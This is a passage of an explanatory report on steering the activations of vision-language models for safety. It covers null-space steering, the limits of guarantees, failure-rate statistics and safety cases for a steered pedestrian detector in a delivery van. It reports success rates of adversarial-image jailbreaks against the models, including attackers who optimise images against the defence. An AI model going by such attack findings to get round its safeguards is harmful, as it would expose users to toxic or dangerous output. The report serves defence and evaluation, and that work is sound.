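$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

To protect harmless inputs, the team collects their activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$ and constructs $\Delta$ so that $\Delta h_i = 0$ for each one. This also protects every weighted sum of the samples. If $h = c_1 h_1 + \dots + c_n h_n$, then

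$$\Delta h = c_1 \Delta h_1 + \dots + c_n \Delta h_n = 0$$

and so $h' = h$ at any strength. Mathematicians call the set of all such sums the span of the samples.

To get a matrix with this property, the team writes $\Delta = MP$. The projection $P$ removes whatever part of an activation lies in the span and keeps the rest, so $\Delta$ sends the span to zero for any $M$. The team then fits $M$ to activations from malicious inputs so that the edit moves them towards refusal.

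Suppose the sampled harmless activations are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Their span contains every activation whose third coordinate is zero, so $P$ keeps only the third coordinate. Suppose also that $M$ maps (0, 0, 1) to (2, 0, 0), which pushes the model towards refusal.

| Input | Activation | After steering, $\lambda$ = 1 | After steering, $\lambda$ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, in the span | (5, −3, 0) | (5, −3, 0) | (5, −3, 0) |
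| Harmless, slightly outside | (2, 1, 0.2) | (2.4, 1, 0.2) | (4, 1, 0.2) |
| Malicious, outside the span | (1, 2, 3) | (7, 2, 3) | (31, 2, 3) |
| Malicious, in the span | (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4, 0) |

Steering changes a harmless input that lies slightly outside the span, and the change grows with the steering strength. At a strength of 5, the input's first coordinate doubles. Steering also leaves a malicious input inside the span unchanged, because the proof depends only on where an activation lies, not on the user's intent.

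In the 13-billion-weight LLaVA-1.5, each activation has 5,120 numbers. If the harmless samples varied in all 5,120 dimensions, no direction would be left for steering. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat directions in which the samples vary very little as if they didn't vary at all. The edit can then slightly change even the sampled activations, so the guarantee becomes approximate.

The opposite problem arises with few samples, because a new photograph's activation will almost certainly have a component outside their span. LLaVA's general test scores stopped improving at about eight harmless activations, which span at most eight of its 5,120 dimensions, so the theorem alone can't explain why the model kept its ordinary performance.

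The way the team computes $M$ explains this better. Under the published formula, the edit depends only on how much an activation overlaps with the malicious samples after projection. The team used 96 malicious samples, so the edit responds to at most 96 directions, and a harmless input that overlaps little with those samples will barely change. The design is reasonable but gives no exact guarantee for new inputs.

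(The formula for $M$ doesn't quite minimise the objective that the paper states, because the derivation combines two terms incorrectly. The null-space property holds for any $M$, so the mistake doesn't affect it.)

### How NullSteer performed

The main tests used images that the team had altered to provoke toxic text or compliance with harmful requests. The table shows results for the strongest attack, which placed no limit on how much the image could change. ASTRA is an earlier steering defence for VLMs. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

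| Model | Toxicity: unsteered | ASTRA | NullSteer | Attack success: unsteered | ASTRA | NullSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 52.1 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 53.6 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2-VL | 53.4 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 76.4 | 15.5 | 13.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.4 | 25.1 | 22.4 | 53.6 | 12.4 | 10.3 |

Both defences worked far better than no defence. Attacks succeeded on only two or three fewer of the 110 requests with NullSteer than with ASTRA, although the difference was consistent across the three models.

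Steering changed ordinary performance slightly. On MM-Vet, a general test of visual reasoning, MiniGPT-4's score rose from 19.4 to 21.1, LLaVA-1.5's fell from 32.6 to 31.2 and Qwen2-VL's stayed at about 49. Some of this may come from randomness in how the models choose words. On XSTest, which uses safe written instructions to check for over-refusal, all three models did slightly better with steering. The test doesn't include harmless photographs that look alarming.

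The guarantee doesn't cover malicious inputs, so the evidence that NullSteer defends against them is experimental. At one level of image alteration, attacks on MiniGPT-4 succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence, 13.6% with NullSteer when the attacker didn't know about it, and 19.3% when the attacker optimised images against it. NullSteer also transferred unevenly to attacks that put harmful content into generated pictures and lettering. On one set of these, attack success fell from 43.3% to 6.3% in MiniGPT-4, but only from 61.3% to 38.5% in Qwen2-VL.

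### Guarantees that depend on the shape of the data

The most common steering vector is the difference of averages. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) proposes computing it from the examples used to fine-tune the model, and proves that, under two assumptions, the resulting vector points along the shortest route to the boundary between refused and answered requests. A shorter route allows a smaller edit, which should disturb the model less.

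A steering vector computed as the difference between two groups' average activations follows the shortest route across the boundary between them if two assumptions hold. The first is that the activations form an elliptical cloud, dense in the middle and thinner towards the edges. The second is that a flat boundary, perpendicular to one of the cloud's axes, separates the two groups perfectly. If the boundary runs at an angle to the axes, the steering vector leans towards the cloud's longer axis. For a two-dimensional cloud three times as long as it is wide, with the boundary at 45 degrees, the route along the steering vector is 28% longer than the shortest one.

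The experiments used two text-only models and give the theory limited support. In Tülu 3, vectors from three of its own fine-tuning datasets scored between 0.92 and 0.99 at switching answers between refusal and compliance. A vector from an outside dataset scored 0.98, higher than two of the three. Vectors from the same three fine-tuning datasets ranked highest in Llama 3.1, which was not trained on any of them as far as the team knows. Some datasets may provide better contrasts whether or not the model was trained on them.

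The table lists what each guarantee assumes and whether its authors tested the assumption on a VLM.

| Guarantee | Assumption | Tested on a VLM? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues: harmless activations stay unchanged | New harmless activations lie in the span of the samples | Only indirectly, through plots of activations and general test scores |
| Zhu and colleagues: harmless activations stay unchanged | Directions with very little variation can count as having none | Not separately |
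| Cheng and Amo Alonso: the output stays in range | The probe's score matches the output's score for every activation | No, and results from text-only models contradict it |
| Bodin and colleagues: the vector takes the shortest route | Activations form an elliptical cloud | No |
| Bodin and colleagues: the vector takes the shortest route | A flat boundary perpendicular to one axis separates the groups | No |

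### Different vectors with the same effect

If a vector called "honesty" makes a model more honest, it is tempting to conclude that the model represents honesty in that direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone can't justify this conclusion. For a small edit, the model's output scores are approximately

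$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how each output score responds to each coordinate of the activation. If some direction $v_0$ has no effect on the output, then $J v_0 = 0$, and $v + v_0$ has the same effect as $v$. So does $v$ plus any multiple of $v_0$, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when observations can't single out one value for it.

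Suppose the third coordinate has no effect on the later layers for any daytime photograph in a test set. The vectors (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 5) then produce identical answers on those photographs, so no test on them can reveal which vector the engineer is using. If the third coordinate affects answers about night scenes, the two vectors will produce different answers for those scenes.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested for this effect in two text-only models, using five traits that included formality and truthfulness. Adding a random perpendicular direction to a steering vector changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which they count as negligible. Vectors from two different extraction methods also gave similar scores, even though one pair pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54). This similarity in scores is less striking than it looks,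 because two vectors that both had little effect would also score alike.

The models' raw outputs differed. In Qwen2.5, adding the random direction to the formality vector moved the next-token scores by 40.9 units, almost as far as the formality vector itself had moved them (43.7). The trait classifiers did not detect this change, which may be the more important problem in practice. A test that scores only formality can't distinguish between two vectors that affect formality equally but differ in their other effects.

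Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, provide related evidence from three VLMs and three text-only models. They compared activations for the same images under two prompts, such as "Are there people?" and "How many people?", and tried to transform the first set into the second. Adding a fixed vector made the answers more like those to the second prompt, but it can't bring together the activations for images that contain the same number of people. Only a transformation that mixed the coordinates came close to reproducing that grouping. A steered model can therefore give some of the right answers without organising the images as a prompted model would.

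Engineers do best to treat a vector's name as a record of how someone made the vector. If a developer replaces one vector with another that scored the same, the new one needs its own safety tests, particularly under conditions the original tests left out.

### What a run without failures proves

Since the proofs don't reach the output, an operator has to estimate failure rates from trials. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

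$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the 95% upper bound. A system with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | About 6% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 300,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |

A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so supporting a bound of 0.1% would take about 4,700 trials. The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only 80% of them, the bound for a run with no observed failures rises to about $3.75/n$.

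The trials must be independent. Neighbouring video frames show nearly the same scene, so 3,000 frames from ten drives don't count as 3,000 trials. Counting each drive as one trial gives only ten, and ten drives without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% per drive.

Choosing settings on the test data also weakens the bound. Suppose an engineer tries 96 combinations of layer and strength, as many as Gan and colleagues searched, on the same 3,000 images. If every combination has a true failure rate of 0.1%, each has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so about five of the 96 should do so by luck. Quoting the $3/n$ bound for one of those five would be misleading. The best remedy is to fix the settings and then test once on new images. Otherwise, a standard correction for 96 attempts raises the bound to about $7.6/n$.

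The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. A system might never fail by day but fail 2% of the time at night. If a tenth of its use is at night, its overall failure rate is 0.2%, twice the upper bound of 0.1% estimated from 3,000 daytime trials without a failure. The bound is even less reliable against attackers, because they look for inputs that make the system fail. Rewording requests has more than doubled the harmful-answer rate of steered models.

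Even a low failure rate adds up over many decisions, such as the steps of a robot's task. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent decisions is 63%. A system that makes ten decisions a second makes 100,000 in less than three hours, so a rate of 1 in 100,000 per decision could still mean several failures a day. An operator should set a target failure rate per hour of use or per patient, then calculate the rate allowed per decision.

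### Guarantees for a model that can abstain

A model that can abstain doesn't have to answer every case correctly. Conformal methods use labelled examples to decide when it should answer. The basic version returns a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

That guarantee can mislead if the model answers only when the set contains a single option. Suppose a system classifies 1,000 traffic lights, each red or green. For 800 of them, it returns both colours and abstains. For the other 200, it returns one colour, and 100 of those are wrong. The set contains the right colour in 900 of the 1,000 cases, as guaranteed, but half of the system's answers are wrong.

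A version called conformal risk control can limit wrong answers directly. The operator collects $n$ labelled cases and counts the number $k$ that the model would answer wrongly if it abstained below some confidence threshold. The operator then picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{k + 1}{n + 1} \leq \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted rate (not the steering strength here). With 999 cases and a permitted rate of 1%, the threshold may let through up to nine wrong answers. The chance that the model answers the next case wrongly is then at most 1%.

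This guarantee is about the model's outputs, and it holds even if the model's confidence scores are inaccurate. If the scores are poor, the model abstains more often. But the 1% is a share of all cases, so a model that answers only a tenth of them could be wrong in 10% of its answers and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee is also an average over all kinds of case, so the error rate could be much higher for children's X-rays than for adults'.

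The main assumption is that the labelled cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent cases from the same source satisfy this assumption. It usually fails when the system is moved to another hospital or when an attacker chooses the inputs.

Conformal methods also need large samples. Even with no wrong answers, a permitted error rate of 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 labelled cases. This is fewer than the 300,000 needed for the 95% bound because the conformal guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can give a threshold that is too low. Steering changes the model's confidence scores as well as its answers, so the operator has to recalibrate after any change to the vector, layer or strength.

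## What evidence is needed before relying on steering?

A low failure rate on test images doesn't show that a vehicle or a hospital system is safe. Someone also has to explain how the test results relate to the injuries the system could cause. Engineers in several industries do this with a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes one as "a structured argument, supported by evidence" that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

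### From a hazard to a claim

Suppose a company runs a self-driving delivery van on city streets. A VLM checks the front-camera images for pedestrians who are in the van's path or about to enter it, and the van slows down when the VLM reports one. The VLM misses some pedestrians, so the engineers add a "pedestrian" steering vector, like the ones Theodoridis and colleagues took from linear probes.

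The main hazard is that the van hits someone the VLM didn't report. Steering may reduce that hazard but make another more likely. A vector that pushes every image towards "pedestrian" will cause some false reports, and if the van brakes in response to one, a driver behind may run into it.

The claim has to be specific enough to test. It might be that this van fails to slow in time in at most one of every 100,000 encounters with a pedestrian who is in its path or about to enter it. A real developer would derive the figure from accident statistics. A second claim would limit needless braking. "The steered VLM misses fewer pedestrians than the unsteered one" would be a poor main claim, because both could miss far too many.

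Next, the company has to define the operating domain. A van travelling at speed $v$ needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop, where $t$ is the delay before the brakes act and $a$ is the deceleration. With a delay of one second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the van needs about 15 metres at 30 km/h and 33 metres at 50 km/h. A 30 km/h limit would keep the stopping distance within the 20-metre range where Theodoridis and colleagues' probes were almost perfect. Their pedestrian scenes didn't include night driving, and wet roads lengthen braking, so the first operating domain should exclude darkness and rain too.

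Some risk will remain even if the VLM never makes a mistake. If a child runs out from behind a parked car 8 metres ahead, a van at 30 km/h will travel that far before its brakes act. At 15 km/h it could stop in about 6 metres, so the best remedy is to drive more slowly past parked cars. The safety case must describe the risk that remains after such measures and justify accepting it.

The van also needs a fallback for when it leaves its operating domain or part of the system fails. If rain starts or the software that steers the model doesn't load, the van could pull over and stop. Driving on with the unsteered model would be a bad fallback, because the company added steering after finding that this model missed too many pedestrians.

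### Testing on recorded images

It makes sense to test on recorded images first, because this is cheap and can't hurt anyone. The engineers divide their recordings into a tuning set and a test set, keeping each drive and neighbourhood within one set so that nearly identical frames don't end up in both. They choose the layer, strength and threshold on the tuning set and leave the test set untouched until those choices are final. Otherwise, they could conclude that the vector works on new streets when they have only fitted it to streets they used for tuning.

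They then compare the steered model with an unsteered model whose threshold they have tuned just as carefully. Suppose the results are:

| Version | Missed, of 1,000 pedestrians | False reports, in 1,000 empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, original threshold | 40 | 20 |
| Steered | 15 | 60 |
| Unsteered, lower threshold | 16 | 60 |

Lowering the threshold prevents 24 of the 25 misses that steering seems to have prevented compared with the first row, with the same number of false reports. We therefore can't conclude that steering made the model better at recognising pedestrians. The pneumonia experiments with MedGemma gave much the same result.

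If steering still has an advantage, the engineers need to check whether it comes from the chosen direction or whether any equally large change to the activations would help as much. They can compare the pedestrian vector with 19 random vectors of the same length. If it were no better than a random vector, it would beat all 19 only about one time in 20. They should also subtract the pedestrian vector instead of adding it, which should increase misses. If misses fall instead, the explanation for why steering works is probably wrong. Passing both tests doesn't prove that the vector represents pedestrians, since many partly similar directions may work almost as well.

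The engineers should also try a prompt, such as an instruction to look for distant or partly hidden people, and put as much effort into choosing it as into choosing the vector. Without this comparison, they might conclude that they need to edit activations when a prompt would be enough. A prompt is also easier to inspect than a vector.

### Looking behind the average

Steering can reduce misses overall while increasing them for some groups of people. Suppose total misses fall from 40 to 25, but misses among the 50 wheelchair users in the test rise from 2 to 5. A difference of three people could be chance, but it's still a good reason to collect more images of wheelchair users before going further. The engineers also need separate results for children, people in dark clothing, partly hidden people and each range of distances. Distance matters especially because better detection at 40 metres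 does little for a van that needs 15 metres to stop.

A single vector can have dozens of side effects, so the engineers can't assume that only the pedestrian reports have changed. They should also test what the steered model reports about cyclists, traffic lights and road signs.

Altered images can show whether the model's answers still depend on the picture. The engineers can edit a pedestrian out of a photograph, leave the rest unchanged and ask the model again. If it still reports a pedestrian, steering may be producing that answer regardless of the scene. They should also turn the camera by a few degrees, add glare and dirt, and include bus shelters with posters of people. These tests help check whether a vector tuned on clean images will still work on a van that has been on the road for six months.

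### From the simulator to the street

None of the tests so far involves braking. Closed-loop trials add it by letting the steered model's reports control the van, first in a simulator and then on a test track with dummies. A correct report may come too late to be useful. In *BlueGlass* (Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl, 2025), a model called GenerateU processed 1.5 images per second. At that rate, a van at 30 km/h would travel 5.6 metres between images, though faster hardware would shorten the gap. If the report changes from one image to the next, the van may also brake and release repeatedly, which a test on separate images can't reveal.

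The last stage is limited use under supervision, to check whether the test scenes resembled real streets. The company can begin in "shadow mode", in which the steered VLM runs on the van but doesn't control it. After that, the VLM can control the van on a few routes with a safety driver aboard. The company should decide before the trial what would end it, because it's tempting to explain away a failure afterwards.

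Monitoring can fail to reveal that the VLM missed a pedestrian. A false report is obvious because the van brakes for no reason, but if the VLM misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement, nothing happens to expose the error. To find such misses, the company has to compare the VLM's reports with another sensor's data and have people review a random sample of the recordings.

### What standards and laws require

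The standards for road vehicles divide these problems by cause. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a memory fault that changes a number in the steering vector. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough. It applies if the software adds the right vector and the VLM still misses a pedestrian in low sun. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so the company has to deal with deliberate attacks on the van separately.

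ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. ISO's committee explains that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements to ensure an acceptably low risk. The document instead gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project, much like the van's safety case.

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL 4600, 2023) also centres on a safety case. It assumes the vehicle drives without human supervision, so it fits the finished van but not a feature that assists a human driver. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for highly automated vehicles and presents UL 4600 and ISO 5083 as ways to fill the gap. But UL describes its own requirements as "necessary, but possibly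 not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for medical devices that could suit steering. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) lets a manufacturer describe future changes when it first applies to sell a device. The plan has to explain how the manufacturer will develop and validate each change, and assess its impact. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). A plan for a steered X-ray model might allow the steering strength to vary between two tested values, specify which X-rays to use for retesting, and block the release of any change that increased missed findings. It's an open question whether the FDA would accept such a plan.

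In August 2026 the FDA also published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no rules and is open for comment until 19 October. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the paper notes that changes to the underlying model, prompts, retrieval strategies or guardrails can change a device. A new steering vector would raise the same problem, because it can also change the device.

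The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), delayed these duties. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Road vehicles come under a different part of the Act, so most of these duties won't apply to them directly, but the EU intends to put corresponding requirements into its vehicle laws.

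The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The van's VLM would meet that definition, but a VLM on the same van that only helped the company plan faster delivery routes would not.

| Document | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 edition current, under revision |
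| ISO 21448 | 2022 edition current, due for revision |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 edition current, due for revision |
| UL 4600 | Third edition (March 2023) current |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Final since December 2024, current version August 2025 |
| FDA guidance on the full life cycle of AI devices | Draft since January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Not yet applicable |

The next edition of ISO 26262 is not close to publication. Its first part was still a working draft in March 2026, although UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) had suggested a release in 2027.

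No clause title in ISO/PAS 8800 refers to editing activations, and ISO states that the document doesn't focus on the details of specific AI methods. The published scopes of ISO 21448 and UL 4600 don't mention editing activations either. The EU amendment lists some technical safeguards against the generation of abusive images, including refusal training, prompt design and filters, but not steering. The requirements still apply to a steered model, because they concern the risks of the whole system, whichever technique its developers use.

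### Any change reopens the evidence

The test results apply only to the configuration tested. For a steered VLM, this includes the steering vector, the layer and tokens it edits, its strength, any condition that triggers it, the model version, the prompt and the numerical precision. The company should give the whole configuration a single version number. When the van starts, its software can check each file against the approved version and keep the van parked if anything differs.

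Low numerical precision can cancel a steering edit. Developers often store activations in shorter number formats to save memory and time. Between 128 and 256, bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can represent only whole numbers. If one coordinate of an activation is 200 and the edit adds 0.4, the result rounds back to 200, whereas a 32-bit format would give 200.4. The van's log would still show that the correct vector was loaded at the correct strength, even though part of the edit had disappeared.

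Established standards already deal with this kind of control. Part 8 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers supporting processes such as configuration and change management. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on retraining, re-validation and re-approval. A new steering vector doesn't retrain the model, but it can change the model's behaviour as much as retraining does, so treating it as a change of settings would be a mistake. The FDA also treats the plan for changes as needing control. RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance added a section on version control and maintenance of these plans.

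Reopening the evidence doesn't always mean repeating every test. The engineers can start by running the old and new configurations on the same images and comparing individual answers as well as totals. Both versions might miss 10 of 1,000 pedestrians, but if the new misses are all at close range, the van has become more dangerous. If the engineers adjust the vector after seeing these results, the images have become tuning data, and the final test needs new images.

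### Should evidence from inside the model count?

Testing for rare failures is expensive, so it would help if engineers could get some assurance by examining the model itself. People disagree about whether this interpretability evidence should count towards approval or only help engineers find faults.

The argument for counting evidence from analysing a model's internals is that tests cover only the situations someone thought to include. Suppose an analysis shows that the van's VLM recognises pedestrians partly by the pavement beside them. An engineer could then predict that it will miss people on roads without pavements, even if the test set has no such roads. Engineers in other fields already accept this kind of understanding as evidence. Bridge designers, for example, use the properties of steel to calculate how much load a bridge can carry, without having to build and test hundreds of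 bridges.

But engineers have long tested the theory behind those calculations, and no comparably tested theory exists for VLMs. A probe can detect information that the model ignores, and vectors pointing in quite different directions can have the same measured effect. A clear picture of the model's "pedestrian" direction might also reassure an inspector more than it should. The FDA's discussion paper instead focuses on performance, which is also how medical boards judge doctors. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), it proposes an assessment modelled on the training of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use.

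Nandigramwar and colleagues argue that no single safety tool gives enough assurance and that developers should combine tools for examining a model's internals with tests of its output. They used sparse autoencoders to find misleading associations that a VLM had learned. This is a good use of interpretability because an engineer can confirm a suspected fault with new images. Finding no faults is much weaker evidence that the model is sound, since the method may have missed some.

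The disagreement is mainly about whether internal measurements predict failures, which engineers can test. Before running the VLM on new scenes, they could use its activations on earlier images to predict the types of scene where it will miss pedestrians. If the predictions are consistently right, the measurements should be given some weight, in proportion to their measured accuracy. Steering studies haven't yet shown that internal measurements can predict missed pedestrians or missed medical findings, so for now it seems right to use interpretability to find faults and to base approval on tests of the whole system.

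### Steering alone or behind another safeguard

If the steered VLM is the van's only way of detecting pedestrians, every miss is a failure of the whole system. Supporting a claim of one failure in 100,000 encounters would take about 300,000 independent encounters without a miss. A fleet with 1,000 encounters a day would need 300 days, and any configuration change during that time could restart the count.

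A separate emergency brake with its own radar changes the calculation. The probability that both fail is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{VLM misses}) \times P(\text{brake misses} \mid \text{VLM misses})$$

If the VLM misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the brake misses one in 100 of those, the combined miss rate is one in 100,000. The brake's rate needs to be measured on the pedestrians the VLM misses, not on pedestrians in general, because both systems may struggle to detect a small child half hidden by a parked car. If the brake misses 20% of the pedestrians the VLM misses, the combined rate is one in 5,000, 20 times the claimed rate.

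That second figure is difficult to measure. To show that the brake misses at most 1% of the pedestrians the VLM misses, the engineers need to test it on about 300 such pedestrians with no failures. At one VLM miss per 1,000 encounters, collecting these cases on the street would again take about 300,000 encounters. A separate brake lets the engineers recreate the VLM's known misses on a test track and test the brake on them repeatedly, but they still have to show that the recreated scenes resemble the real ones.

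The monitor must also be independent of the VLM. A probe on the VLM's activations requires almost no extra hardware, but if the vision encoder fails to capture a pedestrian, the probe will miss the pedestrian too. A second camera system may fail in the same low sun. Radar has different weaknesses, so it complements a camera better than a second camera does.

A third arrangement gives a conventional pedestrian detector control of the brakes and allows the VLM only to reduce the van's speed. The VLM can't cancel braking, so if it misses someone, the detector can still brake as it would without the VLM. The engineers would have to show that the extra slowing is acceptable and that the VLM can't delay the detector, for instance by using too much of a shared processor, but this is much easier than making a safety case that relies on steering alone.

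Some evidence suggests that a conventional detector would be the better choice for the main role. Nandigramwar and colleagues compared models on EuroCity Persons, a collection of street images with labelled pedestrians, using average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for finding and locating objects. A detector trained on that collection scored 66.4. Without such training, the best vision-language system scored 22.1, and the three that generated text scored below 3. The 2025 comparison didn't include steering, and it required accurate outlines that the van wouldn't need. Newer VLMs might therefore do much better at simply reporting a pedestrian.

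This safety case would remain valid only if the company kept the VLM in its limited role. If the company later raised the speed limit to 50 km/h because the steered VLM usually detected distant pedestrians before the detector did, the van's safety would depend on the VLM, and the company would need the evidence it had originally been able to do without.
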